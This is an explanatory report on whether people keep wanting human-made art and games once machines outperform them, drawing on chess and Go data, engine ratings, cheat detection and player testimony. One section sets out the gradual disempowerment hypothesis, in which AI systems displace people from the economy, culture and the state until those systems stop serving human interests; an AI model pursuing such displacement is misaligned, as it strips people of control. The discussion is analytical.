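# Human demand for human-made culture after machines outperform people

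## What the question is and what would have to be true

Human demand for human-made culture is the wish to read, watch, hear or play against what people have made, and the time and money they spend on it. It became a practical question once computer programs could do some of the same things better. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess and Go programs, which players call engines, are now far stronger than any person. Generative AI systems now produce pictures, poems, songs and video that compete with human work. In this report, a work is human-made if a person chose its substance, whatever tools helped. The human premium is the extra liking, attention or money that a work gets because people believe a person made it.

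Artists and writers have a stake in whether that premium lasts. The answer also matters to a larger argument about whether people could keep control of their culture if economic and political power passed to AI systems.

### The hopeful claim

The optimistic answer starts from chess, which people kept playing and watching after engines became unbeatable. They must therefore care more about human play than about the best play. If they feel the same about art, books and music, they will go on wanting human makers, and their demand will keep culture in human hands.

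Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made most of this argument to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen doubted that a model would ever write a poem as good as Pablo Neruda's best, which he rated 10 out of 10. Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He said Cowen would admire the technical feat, but that what people care about in great art is the person, or the fact that a person produced it. He said the best chess players know that engines outclass them but stay obsessed with beating their human opponents, while viewers soon get bored watching two AIs play. Altman had already stated the general premise in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. He also bases a market forecast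 on it, and The Decoder quotes his bet that human-created and human-curated content "all goes up in value dramatically".

Altman sells these systems, so he has an interest in the reassuring answer, but writers who dislike them also reach it. James Marriott, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Why human creativity matters in the age of AI*, finds the idea of a book-writing machine "almost unbearably sad" but expects human literature to keep its readers. He argues that part of the pleasure of a poem, as of athletics, is amazement that somebody could do it. A car would cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but that would be a different race. He expects a flood of machine work to raise the price of human work, much as cheap prints added to the mystique of original paintings. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, extends the chess example to live music, which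 people pay for despite limitless recordings, and to novels, which they read to learn what it is like to be a particular human in a particular place.

In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), the economist Alex Imas predicted growth in what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where a human in the loop is part of the product's value. He argues that automation makes ordinary commodities cheaper, which raises real incomes, and that richer people shift their spending toward things whose appeal depends on who provided them. He does not rule out a fall in labour's share of the whole economy, but claims it will not reach zero.

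Most of these writers discuss only demand. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson also discusses who decides what counts as art, in a talk that Newport quotes in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*. Sanderson says machines may produce manuscripts endlessly, but people define what art is, and "all we have to do is say 'no.'"

The claim is strong because it does not depend on machines failing at anything. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a philosophy blog post, separates what computers cannot do from what is valuable for humans to do, and warns against assuming that the two will keep overlapping. Each new model weakens a defence of human art that rests on machine incompetence, but not necessarily one that rests on what audiences value.

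### What "outperform" means in a game and in art

In chess, "outperform" has an exact meaning. Players win, lose or draw, and the Elo system rates them from those results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will split the points from their games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten out of every eleven game points. An engine that keeps winning is the better player, even if critics find its games ugly.

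Poems don't compete directly as chess players do, so a claim that a machine's poem is better has to rest on judgments, sales or attention, which often disagree. The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?*, a reply to Altman, questions whether poetry is like chess and names three ways in which people settle what is excellent: later poets take up earlier ones, critics compare works, and ordinary readers make up their minds. Cowen made a similar point to Altman, suggesting that humanity decides what counts as a 10 only collectively, through a slightly mysterious process that is full of history. Altman thought that such a process could still supply a training signal. Perhaps it could, but a process that takes decades is a poor way to tell whether machines have outperformed people.

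Readers may also count who made a poem as part of its merit. If they do, a machine's poem starts at a disadvantage that better writing cannot remove. Researchers can hide the author's name to get what is called a blind judgment, but they may then exclude something that readers were right to care about. So the claim "AI outperforms poets" is usable only when the writer specifies the measure, for instance by saying that readers who did not know the source preferred the machine's poems.

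A second difference between games and works matters more for the hopeful claim. Human tournaments have rules about who may make the moves, and organisers can keep engines out, though this takes work. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* describes frequent accusations of cheating, and a 2006 world championship match in which a contestant wanted arbiters present for bathroom breaks. Spectators still see a named person at a board, with officials watching. A reader gets only a finished text, which does not show its provenance (who or what made it, and how), and an AI-generated novel can stand on the same shelf as any other. Engines have never played in the human championship, but machine-made songs and books compete directly with human-made ones for listeners and buyers.

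Alberto Romero, who makes the chess argument in his newsletter, concedes part of this. A reader objected that liking the creator is not the same as liking the creation, and that equally powerful AI work might please people just as much. Romero agreed that art is not competitive in the way sport is, but replied that he watches Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, for beautiful chess by a fellow human he can identify with, as well as for the contest. That is a fair account of one spectator, but it makes the argument depend on a guess about how widely that feeling extends rather than on a fact about chess.

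### What people want when they want a human

Altman's phrase about caring for the person "or that a person produced it" runs together two different wishes, and his chess example illustrates another.

Spectators at a chess match or a concert want to watch a person do something difficult under pressure. They value the performance itself, so a machine that gets a better result is not a substitute.

Someone buying a handmade bowl may care that a human made it but not which human. Imas reports an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, that comes close to testing this preference. People bid for physical art prints, and the experimenters varied how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. These figures measure a premium for exclusivity, which AI involvement weakened. They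 do not show how much more people would pay for a print because a human made it.

A still narrower wish is for contact with a particular person. Marriott takes comfort from "Dover Beach" because Matthew Arnold felt the despair it records. He also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker on collectors who pay far more for John F. Kennedy's golf clubs than identical clubs would cost. Fans who follow a singer's life want this kind of contact too. Marriott concedes that audiences could be fooled, but he thinks it would take an elaborate deception, with a fake author who gives newspaper interviews.

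Evidence about one of these wishes is weak evidence about the others. Chess shows a lasting demand for human performance and for known players, but it reveals little about whether people care that an unnamed human wrote the music in a café. For many purchases, people want none of the three. In *A note on the threat to art from AI*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) first took comfort in the thought that art's value lies partly in how someone made it. Bertram then remembered that people shopping at IKEA want a lamp that looks good, works and costs little, and mostly don't care who made it.

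### Culture and gradual disempowerment

"Culture" can mean art, media and games. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sense: "beliefs, practices, values, and all forms of art and media". The hopeful claim is much easier to support in the narrow sense. A novel has a price and a named author, so a buyer who wants a human author can at least ask for one. Beliefs and values have no named author, and people pick them up from conversation, schooling and news, usually without choosing a source. Marriott comes closest to the broader sense with the example of radio phone-ins, whose callers interest listeners because they are people and not because they are good analysts. That seems right, but listeners can enjoy hearing a person's opinion even if the caller got it from a machine.

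The broad sense matters because of the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because at each step it is the more competitive option. These three systems would then drift away from serving people once they no longer depended on human participation. People could lose their share of influence while still living well, which is relative disempowerment, or become unable to secure even their basic interests, which is absolute disempowerment. If the hopeful claim is true, culture is at least a partial exception, because people stay necessary there as long as other people want them.

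### Five conditions

Five things must be true for demand to keep culture in human hands. None of the writers above sets out this list, which is this report's own analysis.

1. People prefer human makers even when the machine's work is as good or better. Chess and Go test this most cleanly, since nobody disputes which side is stronger. For pictures and poems the test is the label experiment, in which researchers show people the same work under different statements of who made it.

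2. People can tell which is which, either unaided or through a label that they have reason to trust. Blind judgments of pictures and poems test the unaided eye and ear, and books certified as human-written test the label. Streamed music and AI-generated video test what happens where both kinds of work sit side by side.

3. The preference governs their time and money. What people say they want (stated preference) can differ from what they choose (revealed preference), so audiences for games, purchases of certified books and plays on streaming services count for more than surveys. The sums also have to be large. The economist Philip Trammell, replying below Imas's essay, noted that the rich have long spent more than the poor on human performers, yet societies hundreds of times richer than those of the Dark Ages still spend a share of about zero on them, mostly because inventors kept supplying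 other things to buy. Bertram adds that great artists come out of a wider trade of teachers, dealers, critics and lesser artists. A premium that feeds only a few stars might leave nobody to succeed them.

4. The credited person has creative control, meaning the power to decide what the work contains. A human name or face does not guarantee it. One reader told Bertram that if audiences insist on human authors, people will present AI work as their own. Synthetic performers test this condition, as do the rules by which certifiers decide how much machine help an author may use. So do chess and Go, whose players can now learn their moves from engines.

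5. The audience keeps its means, its channels and its own taste. People need income to spend, ways of finding human work, and preferences that are still theirs. Kulveit and colleagues observe that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so Sanderson's "no" depends on who has been forming the taste of those who say it. Streaming and video services test the channels. No present case tests the loss of income, because people still hold the money, and that part has to rest on argument.

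If people preferred human-made work, could recognize it and spent money on it, human makers would have a market. But that market could include a singer who performs songs written by a model to an audience found by an algorithm. Sanderson's conclusion therefore also requires human makers to have creative control and an independent audience.

Even a market for human-made work can fail to appear. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined preference, recognition and payment together in three studies with 1,025 participants. People designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For the rival games, a language model wrote the instructions by itself in a single message, and the same agent did the coding. "Human-made" therefore meant that a person supplied the ideas. Buyers named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of the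 plain game it was based on. A random draw then set the price, and they paid it only if it was below their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate that maximum.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Games by creative professionals, tested later, also fetched less than the AI's. Labels showing who designed each game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, even though buyers correctly recalled the label for 92.8% of games. The lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money did not help the human games either. Buyers without labels put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones, so they could not tell the two kinds apart.

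This is good evidence against a general premium for anything made by a person, but weaker evidence about art. The buyers were choosing a minute's amusement for a few cents, which is closer to buying Bertram's lamp than a novel, and Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far the result extends to music or books. The buyers also knew the designer only as another participant, and the paper leaves open whether familiarity between maker and buyer would produce a preference that the label did not.

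## Chess since computers became unbeatable

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier and lost this one by a single point, so it was still possible to doubt which of them was stronger. But many people saw the result as a turning point. Sam Kahn, a tournament player who wrote about the match for Persuasion, recalls a newscaster announcing that "the future of humanity is on the line".

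According to Marginal Revolution's *Observations on computer chess spectatorship* (2010), even the fifth-best program was by then much stronger than the best human players. Deep Blue filled two towers, each two metres tall, but current engines can run on a phone. Sherwood News' *Chess is big business now* (2024) put the rating of a top engine above 3500.

Javokhir Sindarov, the challenger in the 2026 world championship match, was rated 2782 when it began, the fourth highest rating in the world, according to Hindustan Times' *Gukesh vs vs Sindarov live updates, World Chess Championship Game 1* (2026). That is about 718 points below an engine rated 3500. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the rating gap, which here gives 0.016. Sindarov could therefore expect about a point and a half from a hundred games against the engine, for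 example from three draws and 97 losses. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against one another, so human and engine ratings may not be exactly comparable.

Only other engines can now seriously challenge a chess engine. The free program Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) final that ended in April 2026, beating a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41. It was Stockfish's nineteenth TCEC title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

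### Players and audiences

Most numbers on human chess come from Chess.com, the largest chess website, which opened in 2007. It had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to its announcement *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). But a member is anyone who has ever registered, so the total keeps rising even when people stop playing.

Chess.com reported in *The Board Report* (2026) that an average of 9.7 million people used its site each day in the first quarter of 2026, 17.7% more than a year before, and that they played 2.6 billion games in the quarter. On 17 February alone, people played 23,035,551 games against each other on the site, according to *State of Chess*, Chess.com's summary of a company broadcast.

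These counts are hard to compare. Sherwood News cites 12.5 billion games for 2023, or about 34 million a day, while 2.6 billion in a quarter is about 29 million a day. By these figures, people played less in 2026 than in 2023, although the site had gained some 150 million members since the end of 2022. The February count excludes games against computer opponents, which the larger totals may include, so the drop could reflect a difference in what was counted. Play rose over the last year, but it has not grown as fast as membership.

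Human tournaments also draw large audiences online. Viewers watched 12.6 million hours of the 2021 world championship match, with a peak audience of 613,000, according to *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021), a press release from the chess company Play Magnus Group. Carlsen then gave up the title, but the 2023 match without him still drew over 11 million hours (Chessdom, 2024). The Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger, drew 3.9 million hours and a peak audience of 215,000 in 2024, according to the streaming analysts Stream Hatchet (2024). In 2025 chess joined the Esports World Cup, a festival of competitive video gaming, and drew 2.85 million hours and a peak audience of 254,003 (Gaming Amigos, 2025).

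Sponsors and organisers put substantial money into these events. The prize fund for the world championship match rose from $2.2 million in 2023, according to Front Office Sports' *In chess fight for attention its most important event is a step*, to $2.5 million in 2026. The software company Salesforce is the title sponsor of the 2026 match, and each player earns $200,000 per win, according to The Indian Express' *Gukesh vs Sindarov, World Chess Championship 2026* (2026). Carlsen earned $250,000 for winning the 2025 Esports World Cup, and four players shared $450,000 at the finals of the 2026 Grand Chess Tour, according to *Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu wins Grand Chess Tour 2026* (2026) from FIDE, the international chess federation.

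Little of this money reaches ordinary professionals. According to Sherwood News, many of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, live modestly and earn their income mainly from teaching. Chess.com, by contrast, takes in over $100 million a year. Human chess has kept its audience, but only a few people make a living just by playing.

Engine championships are free to watch and offer far better chess than human ones. Chess.com promoted its own in *Live Now* with the claim that "computer chess matches are the wave of the future", and its engines play around the clock. The best audience figure comes from Chessdom, which covers the rival TCEC closely. Its *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* reports that, over 24 days, about 229,000 users followed the first stage of the tenth season, which was held between 2016 and 2018. That was 83% more than the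 season before, and Chessdom expected the next stage to double it.

This figure is not directly comparable with the hours watched at a title match, and it predates the online boom. But to equal the 12.6 million hours of the 2021 match, those 229,000 users would have had to watch for an average of 55 hours each. Chessdom claimed at the time that the engine event rivalled the top invitational tournaments for people, and it may have rivalled some. HyperX's *How Twitch is helping chess earn new fans in the 21st century* describes a list of the most-watched chess channels for one June during the pandemic, which included TCEC's channel. So engine chess has a following, though a channel that seldom stops broadcasting can accumulate many viewing hours from a small audience.

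Marginal Revolution offered several reasons why few people enjoy watching chess engines play each other live. There is little suspense, since a viewer might as well read the moves afterwards. The play is so good that spectators often cannot tell where the loser went wrong, even with an engine's help. The games are also long and partly staged. In the final of TCEC's 27th season, the median game lasted four hours and 25 minutes, 47% of games were draws, and a person, Jeroen Noomen, picked the openings (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025).

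Some of these reasons have little to do with a wish for human players. Audiences may avoid engine chess because it is hard to follow, which need not be true of a machine-made novel. PogChamps, a tournament for popular internet streamers, most of them known for other games, is better evidence of interest in the people themselves. Its third edition drew as many as 370,000 viewers at once, according to Inven Global's *Chess viewership bigger than Overwatch on Twitch*. That is well above the peak for the 2024 Candidates. Those viewers chose to watch amateurs they already knew over the best chess by either machines or people.

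### Why chess grew

The growth came in bursts, more than twenty years after Deep Blue. Chess on Twitch, the main site for live game streaming, averaged 3,298 viewers at a time in January 2020 and 24,048 a year later, about seven times as many, according to TwitchTracker figures in Hot Gamez News' *Chess is having a moment on Twitch* (2021). Covid lockdowns began between those two months, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy, in October 2020.

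A second burst came at the turn of 2023, when traffic to Chess.com nearly doubled in under two months. On 20 January people played 31.7 million games on the site, a record at the time. PC Gamer's *'Honestly, this sucks,' says Chess.com as its servers can't keep up* reports that the company credited the drama and the lockdowns, a social media picture of the footballers Messi and Ronaldo at a chessboard, a cheating scandal, entertaining streamers and a computer opponent with a cat's face.

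Streamers probably did as much as any event to draw people to chess. In 2022 viewers watched 12.7 million hours of grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's channel, according to Stream Hatchet, slightly more than they watched of the whole 2021 title match. Front Office Sports argued in 2023 that attention had moved from slow classical games to faster chess and to personalities. None of these causes requires engines to be stronger than people. An earlier American boom had similar causes and happened without engines. Membership of the US Chess Federation soared between 1956 and 1972, as Bobby Fischer rose from teenage prodigy to world champion, according to Sherwood News.

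Any damage or boost to interest in chess from losing to a machine should have shown between 1997 and 2019, but evidence for those years is patchy. Chess.com says it grew far more slowly in its first decade than it did later, when it averaged almost 12 million new members a year. Chessdom repeats a report that 100 to 200 million people a day followed the 2013 match between Viswanathan Anand and Carlsen on television in India and Norway. Norway has only about five million people, so nearly all of those viewers would have been in India, and the figure is hard to trust without knowing who measured it. Membership records from national federations would be better evidence, because the federations existed before and after 1997. On the available evidence, chess may have shrunk a little, held steady or grown slowly over those two decades.

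Demand for human chess therefore survived machine superiority. The record does not show whether that superiority created any of the demand, or whether chess would be even more popular if engines had stayed weak. Engines may have helped indirectly, as tools. Chess.com sells subscribers unlimited computer analysis of their games, and according to Marginal Revolution, people enjoy a live human game more when they can see a computer's evaluation of the moves. But a weaker engine than today's could have provided much of that benefit.

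### Machines as opponents

In early 2023, a computer opponent helped attract people to chess. Mittens, a Chess.com bot with a cat's face, beat most people who played it and sent them silly messages that ended in "meow". Chess.com named it as one of the causes of its record month.

Bots have been a regular part of Chess.com for years. Its app advertises over 100 of them, according to Similarweb's *Chess*. When *The Queen's Gambit* came out, the site had bots ready that were named after the show's heroine. *New Tournaments, Courses, Bots And More*, one of the company's monthly updates, lists five bots for the Christmas holidays, including one called Leftover Turkey. ChessKid, the company's sister site for children, has a bot modelled on the streamer Levy Rozman, according to its *Chess 2026 mid year updates* (2026).

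The share of games played against bots is uncertain. Bots took part in roughly a fifth of the 2.6 billion games played in early 2026, if that total includes games against bots and 17 February was a typical day. Most players still chose human opponents, although bots are always available and don't cheat or insult anyone after a loss.

The popularity of bots weakens the claim that people want only human opponents. Playing differs from watching in this respect, because a suitable bot can offer much of what a player enjoys. Kahn says he plays to enjoy the process and to surprise himself by playing a little better than last time. But designers make most bots attractive by giving them a character and limiting their strength, so that they resemble human opponents. Vinay Bhat, who directs AI engineering at Chess.com, is developing bots that play "in a much more human-like manner". If he succeeds,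 playing a bot may feel the same as playing an ordinary game against a human stranger.

People can play a stronger bot at home, but it would be a poor substitute for a famous player. Over 225,000 people joined a single game against Rozman in which the crowd voted on its moves, and 143,000 joined one against Carlsen. In early 2026, more than 77,000 played Judit Polgar, the subject of a Netflix documentary, who checkmated them in 27 moves.

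### How chess keeps engines out

This demand for human play would be hard to satisfy if players could secretly use an engine's moves. Organisers and websites try to prevent this with rules, supervision, statistics and bans. Organisers of major tournaments search and watch players. For online prize events, Chess.com makes titled players run Proctor, a program that monitors their computers. The company says Proctor has significantly reduced cheating, but gives no figure.

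Supervision also hurts honest players. In the Chess.com Open of 2026, some players who lost their connection received no points for the next round. After grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly, Chess.com changed the rule so that disconnected players return in the following round.

Nobody can supervise 23 million games a day in this way, so websites compare players' moves with an engine's choices. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an investigator first sets aside opening moves that the player could have memorised, forced replies, and positions where one side is already winning easily. Players with a certain rating find the engine's first choice in 40% of the remaining positions, but one of them finds it in 70 out of 100 such positions over several games.

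The expected number of matches is 40. If each position counts as an independent trial, the standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 4.9. The player's result is about six standard deviations above the expected number. An honest player at this level would do that well by luck about once in a billion attempts. An investigator would still want to know whether the player had improved, and might check how long each move took, since a cheat may spend the same few seconds on easy and hard moves.

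A single game gives much weaker evidence. An honest player has about a 2% chance of matching the engine in at least 18 of 30 positions, a 60% rate that might look suspicious to an opponent. Chess.com's 23 million games in a day include 46 million individual performances, so a rule that punished every such score would punish nearly a million honest performances daily. Websites therefore need a long record or a very high threshold. A careful cheat could still evade either, because a strong player who consults an engine once per game adds only one match in 30.

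Sherwood News reported about 90,000 bans a month in 2024. Chess.com closed 163,856 accounts for fair-play violations in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026) and 148,623 in June (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026). Titled players held 20 of the accounts closed in May and 18 of those closed in June. The totals alone don't show whether the rise since 2024 came from more cheating, more players or better detection.

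Cheating accusations also do damage when nobody can prove or disprove them. The 2006 quarrel over bathroom breaks began because one side suspected the other of getting computer help in the bathroom. In 2022 Carlsen lost to the young American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and accused him of cheating. Nobody produced physical evidence against Niemann, who sued Carlsen and others for $100 million before the parties settled. The dispute itself attracted an audience and became the subject of a Netflix documentary.

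Besides supervising play, investigators can compare a player's moves with those an engine would choose, a check that few other parts of culture have. Even so, keeping engine help out of human chess takes software, staff and well over a hundred thousand account closures a month.

### What engines changed for players and viewers

Players may not use engines during a game, but they may use them as much as they like to prepare. A player can memorize twenty moves from a computer and repeat them at the board, and they count as the player's own. In chess, then, "human-made" means that a person chose or remembered every move without help during the game.

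The sixth game of the 2026 title match shows how players now combine prepared and unprepared play. Sindarov opened with a line he had studied for the match, in which he gave up a rook for a knight. The commentator Peter Leko gasped and compared him to Kasparov. Later, when neither side was objectively winning, Sindarov could have steered toward a draw but chose an ambitious move that kept the tension. The champion, D. Gukesh, had already spent almost 95 minutes on his first 20 moves. He then made three weak moves and resigned after move 25, according to The New Indian Express' *World Chess Championship*.

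An engine could have helped Sindarov find the sacrifice beforehand and shown him that his later choice was sound. It would have been less useful for judging that Gukesh was uncomfortable and short of time. Kahn writes that grandmasters used to train with human assistants and now train with computers, but players still use human assistants too. Sindarov brought a fellow grandmaster and his longtime coach to the match, and Gukesh brought Grzegorz Gajewski.

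Players who dislike memorised openings can instead play freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game and makes most prepared lines useless. FIDE recognised an official world championship in freestyle chess for the first time in 2026, and Carlsen won it after escaping from a lost position in the third game of the final (FIDE, 2026).

The visible change for viewers is the evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that shows which side is ahead, according to a chess engine, and by how much. A reading of +2.5 means White's advantage is worth roughly two and a half pawns. ESSEC's *Engaging fans in “boring” sports* points out that a classical game can last five or six hours and that a player can spend an hour on one move. Viewers need some help to follow games this slow. One fan in *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, called the bar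 the only way for an audience to see instantly how the players are doing. Others object that it hides the difficulty of the game. A viewer who can see from the bar that a move is a mistake may forget how reasonable it looked to the player.

When Kahn began playing chess tournaments in the 1990s, he enjoyed the argument after a game more than the game itself. The two players went over what should have happened while onlookers of every strength suggested moves. Recently, after what he thought was a brilliant draw, his opponent entered the moves into an engine, which showed one blunder after another. Kahn concludes that people play better chess than ever but that the fun has gone out of it, and he expects the same in the arts.

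The usual reply is that players have adapted. Francisco Toro, whose optimistic essay Kahn was answering, argued that computers had brought a new level of mastery. *A New Paradigm* (2022), a short study from Google, described players who embraced engines for analysis and preparation while the chess community kept growing. A reader of Kahn's essay wrote that sonar has not spoiled fishing for people who just like being out on the water, and advised him to find opponents who feel the same way about chess.

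These replies answer part of the complaint. Millions of people choose to play chess every day, and most presumably enjoy it. But Kahn never predicted that people would stop playing, so the game's growth does not refute him. The reader's advice also works better for one person than for a group. Kahn can leave his own phone in his pocket, but the old argument depended on nobody in the room being able to look up the answer.

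Crowds somewhat like the old one now gather again, at paid events. During the 2026 title match, about a hundred people went to a venue in Mumbai to hear grandmasters explain the games, according to The New Indian Express' *The rise of chess watchalongs in India*. Fans pay around 500 rupees (a little over five dollars) for such events, although FIDE streams the match for free. They come mostly to listen, whereas anyone in Kahn's crowd could suggest a move.

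## Go since AlphaGo

The best Go players stayed ahead of computers for nearly nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to win by brute calculation, and experts thought a program that could beat a top player was still years away, according to The Korea Herald's *On this day in Korea*.

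In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million examples, then improved by playing millions of games against itself. During a game, one neural network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program needed to look ahead only along the more promising lines. Move 37 of the second game became famous because, by Google's estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google rated just as unlikely.

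Everyone who studied the game seriously soon had access to engines of this kind. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind retired AlphaGo the same year, but other programmers used the same approach to build free engines such as Leela Zero and KataGo.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and says no human player has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to score about one point in 1,600 games against it. This estimate is as rough as the one for chess engines.

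### Why Lee left and others stayed

Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, after 24 years as a professional. He told the Yonhap News Agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated", according to the American Go E-Journal.

Chess champions had kept playing for two decades alongside such an entity, and Lee's later remarks help to explain why he did not. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reprints most of Michelle Kim's February 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, in which Lee says that he learned Go as an art and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". He used to inspire fans by finding new ways to play, and he felt that engines had taken away his reason for playing. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with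 AI* quotes him as saying in 2024 that losing had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing".

Altman's argument assumes that players mainly want to beat each other, which engines do not prevent. Lee also wanted to discover how people should play Go, and most of those discoveries now come from engines. His fans could not change that by continuing to watch him. An art or a game can therefore keep its audience and still lose some of its best artists or players.

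Other players welcomed the engines, at least at first. The Chinese champion Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo in 2017 and said it had shown him that no move is unplayable. He had imitated its style during the match to see how it would respond, according to The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017). But in 2021 he told a Chinese news outlet that he found it painful to watch the same opening moves again and again.

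Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, learned Go from her father, a professional, and found that engines contradicted much of her intuition. But when she used an engine to analyse leading men's games, she saw that they made mistakes too, and she stopped thinking of them as invincible. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that women had little access to the male circles where the strongest players trained, whereas anyone can study with an engine. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Two years later Kim Chae-young won the playoffs of the Korean Go League as the only woman in the event. Nam's explanation is plausible, though two players' results cannot prove that engines made the difference.

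### Demand for human Go

Professional Go continued without Lee. *Opening strategies* draws on 31,559 games that 1,852 people played between 2016 and 2024. Fans seem to prefer human games to engine games. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says games between engines are too complex to follow and too flawless to be thrilling. Marginal Revolution published a similar criticism of engine chess.

Whether demand for Go has grown or shrunk since AlphaGo is much less clear than it is for chess. *Opening strategies* calls engines a boon to Go because Lee's defeat brought the game to public attention and engines made good teaching easier to get. These are reasons to expect growth, not counts of players or viewers. *A new era for go* (Kim, 2016) repeated a claim that 5 to 10% of Koreans, especially retirees, played regularly, which would be 2.5 to 5 million people. The claim has no named source, and showing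 a trend would require a later survey that asked the same question.

Other signs from Korea are mixed. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo for the tenth anniversary of Lee's match. The event was named after a maths textbook series and a business newspaper, and the Go channel Baduk TV showed it live, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Shin earned 250 million won, or about $168,000, and a luxury car. Some people are still willing to pay a Go player well, but a special match against a machine is weak evidence about the ordinary tournaments most professionals rely on for their income.

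Korean columnists complain that Go is neglected. The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen* mentions a controversy over a "zero won" budget for Go and blames an indifferent government and society. Another column in the same paper, *Korea's First Go Car Parade*, regrets how quickly excitement faded after a Korean player won the Ing Cup, a major international title, in 2023. The columnists want more support for the game, and they may be comparing the public's interest with the enthusiasm of an earlier generation.

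The trade in Go boards is just as hard to interpret. *Artisan behind Korea's legendary baduk boards* (Park, 2026) profiles a craftsman whose company has 70% of the Korean market and whose sons are expanding exports as demand moves online. They may be looking abroad because the Korean market is shrinking or because foreigners want to buy boards. South Korea's president gave one of the craftsman's boards to Xi Jinping in 2025, so the game still has official prestige.

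None of this evidence tracks audiences, prize money, sponsorship or player numbers before and after 2016, and none of it covers China or Japan. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people still want to watch human Go players, but it does not show how many do or whether that number is falling.

### What professionals learned from engines

The evidence on how engines affected play itself is much better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021.

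The Decision Quality Index compares a player's move with the one KataGo would choose in the same position. KataGo estimates the chance of winning after each move, and the index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their database, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game with its first new sequence at move 8 scores 52, and one with its first at move 20 scores 40.

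The quality of players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the events of 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been slowly declining, since every new game uses up some sequences, but it jumped at the same time. New moves also improved more than others. Before AI, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new moves 1.11 points higher, so the gap shrank to about a tenth of a point.

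Play could have improved after AlphaGo for other reasons, so comparisons between players are useful. *Computers and chess masters* describes two. Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves improved by over half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free engine in 2017, and by about two points before the gain levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The other study found that Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the best evidence that engines caused the improvement, because both groups were playing in the same years. However, the soldiers may also have had less time to study, so access to an engine may not have been the only difference.

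### The first sixty moves

Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60 moves of each game, out of a typical 240 or so, because earlier work had found little sign of learning from AI after that point. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the Go player and blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues that professionals have memorised the engine's openings and otherwise play no better than before. Strong players fill most of the opening with joseki, standard sequences for a corner or side that they know by heart. tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a player in a typical tournament game makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that the decisive ones come later.

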